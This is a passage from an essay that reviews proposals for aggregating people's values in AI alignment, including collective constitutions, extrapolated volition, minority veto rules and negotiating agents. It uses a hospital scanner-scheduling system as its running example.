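Simulated discussions show how easily vague wording can produce agreement. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents negotiate on behalf of invented people with different backgrounds. When the agents wrote a policy in ordinary language, they reached agreement at the earliest possible point in each of 1,000 discussions. When the researchers then had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the agents disagreed. Real people might argue more than simulated ones, but a hospital where everybody endorses "fair access" should still ask them to divide some actual appointments.

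A thin consensus can still be useful as a constraint. For example, it can rule out discrimination by religion even if it doesn't settle whether urgency or waiting time should take priority. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to what people currently accept, since past societies accepted serious injustices. That is a reason to let people revise the principles and to be careful about using today's consensus as a system's objective.

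In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this approach into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to do what its user intends, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, when a doctor tells the scheduling system to scan her patient next, the other patients also have claims, and the system should follow principles that come from a fair process for dealing with such claims.

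One can object that people disagree about which processes are fair, so the regress returns. Even so, the view gives the designer a more definite test than "do what people want". She can ask how she could justify the policy to each affected person. If she can say only that the user preferred it, she hasn't answered that person's claim.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. They reject the idea that the system should satisfy anyone's preferences, whether those of a user, the developer or humanity as a whole. They think preferences are a poor representation of what people value.

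A nurse deciding which patient to see next in an emergency department follows standards for her job that other people have argued over and revised, rather than adding up the preferences of everyone in the waiting room. A system that schedules a hospital's scanner could start from the same standards, and the hospital would not need to work out a theory of fairness first.

However, somebody must still decide who has a stake and what happens if those people can't agree. A hospital chain has more bargaining power than a patient who speaks little of the local language. Existing standards can also be unjust, as they were when the Seattle dialysis committee judged patients by their social worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that giving an AI a specific role narrows the question. People who disagree about justice in general may agree that a scheduler should ignore a patient's income. This reply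 is stronger for a system that schedules scans than for a general-purpose assistant, whose role is new and has few settled standards.

In such a negotiation, fairness judgements would still be evidence about which standards to adopt. If most people who don't know their place in the queue object to a proposed standard, the negotiators have a reason to reconsider it. The system would follow the adopted standards rather than the judgements.

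### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He describes this, in a passage Gabriel quotes, as the wishes people would have if they were better informed, quicker thinkers and "more the people we wished we were". The idea addresses a weakness of surveys, whose answers may rest on false beliefs. If someone favours "longest wait first" only because she wrongly believes that urgent patients can get a scan elsewhere, her answer doesn't reflect what she cares about.

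Baum objects that designers would have to choose how to improve people's views. They could simulate each person thinking alone or people talking to each other, and they would have to decide for how long. Yudkowsky preferred to imagine people growing up together, because social contact would encourage "niceness". Baum replies that groups also pressure their members to conform and favour insiders, and that philosophers have done much of their best work alone.

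More reflection might also lead people to terrible conclusions. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before he became a philosopher, and says nobody knows how typical this one case is. Baum also judges the result of reflection by the common-sense views that reflection was meant to improve. Someone who trusts reflection could say that Benatar made a mistake that more reflection would correct, but she would need some way to tell when people had reflected enough.

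Yudkowsky proposes that when people disagree, the AI should act only where their improved wishes agree. That may be a good safeguard for a machine that could reshape the world, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to give the next appointment to somebody. He also suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. This would protect minorities who care a great deal, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, which is as hard as comparing their utilities.

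The hospital can use a modest version of the idea today by correcting people's factual mistakes, showing them what each schedule would do to different patients, and asking them again. It can then record the answers of these better-informed people, so nobody has to guess what a wiser person would say.

### Asking the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The researchers favoured statements with support across the groups, using a score that multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. This score is the Nash product again, applied to agreement instead of enjoyment. With two groups, a statement supported by 65% of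 each group scores 0.42, while one supported by 90% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.36.

The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and compared it with another trained on rules Anthropic had written. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. These tests don't show whether participants would have approved of how the model handled conflicts between people. The participants wrote the rules, but the researchers chose to recruit Americans and chose the formula that combined the participants' votes.

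OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions that involve values, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts where they didn't. The company chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so the participants acted as advisers.

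Asking people what they can accept may produce more agreement than asking what they like best. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options a society should rule out. They give three grounds for ruling out an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available. They tested their rules on existing surveys and simulated data. In one dataset, people ranked four AI answers to each of 319 ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable. For 175 of the questions, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone who judged it.

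Their preferred rule gives a minority more power to block an option when fewer people support it. Suppose 20 people reject a scanning policy and 80 accept it. Dividing 20 by 80 gives 25%, so the 20 can block the policy if they all rank it in the bottom quarter of the options. If 49 reject it and 51 accept it, the figure rises to 96%, and the 49 can block almost any option they all dislike. If more people reject the policy than accept it, it always fails.

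Dong and colleagues also used data on 301 people's priorities for kidney patients. They made 60 sets of 100 hypothetical patients and counted a person as accepting a patient if that person's priorities gave the patient a positive score. A rule that required only majority support failed to protect a minority in 37 of the 60 sets. A rule that only protected minorities accepted some patients in every set whom most people had rejected. The preferred rule avoided both problems.

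But the options in this test were patients. The rule protects minorities among the people judging, so a group of prejudiced respondents could use it to stop patients they dislike from getting a kidney. A hospital should therefore apply such a rule to scheduling policies and not to individual patients.

Few people have time to discuss every policy, so Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could speak for them. They asked 746 people in the United States to use three methods to help divide budgets for AI safety. On a scale from 1 to 10, people gave 7.6 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to having an agent interview them and then argue for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. They considered the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves. The other people in each discussion were simulated, so the study didn't test how people would react to losing an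 argument to a real opponent's agent.

Giving each person an agent doesn't guarantee them equal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got results closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one particular language model. If a hospital used such agents, patients who knew how to instruct them would have an advantage, much like patients who telephone every day. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system in this way.

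### Conflicts in developers' governing documents

Developers already have to tell their systems what to do when people want different things. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's own most basic rules come first, followed by instructions from the businesses that build products on its models, and then those from users. This ranking determines whom the system should obey when instructions conflict, but not whose interests should come first when two people have the same authority, as the parent and the child may have in the family's kitchen, or when the people affected give no instructions.

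Anthropic draws a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, businesses and users, but should also consider other people's interests. If it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Anthropic also encourages Claude to act in ways that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance as one way to think about what to do.

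That guidance treats ideas about fairness as considerations to weigh, which is close to using them as evidence. It contains no welfare rule, and a general-purpose assistant may be better off without one. A hospital using such an assistant to schedule its scanner would still have to write its own policy on urgency and waiting times, and decide which patients to consult about it.
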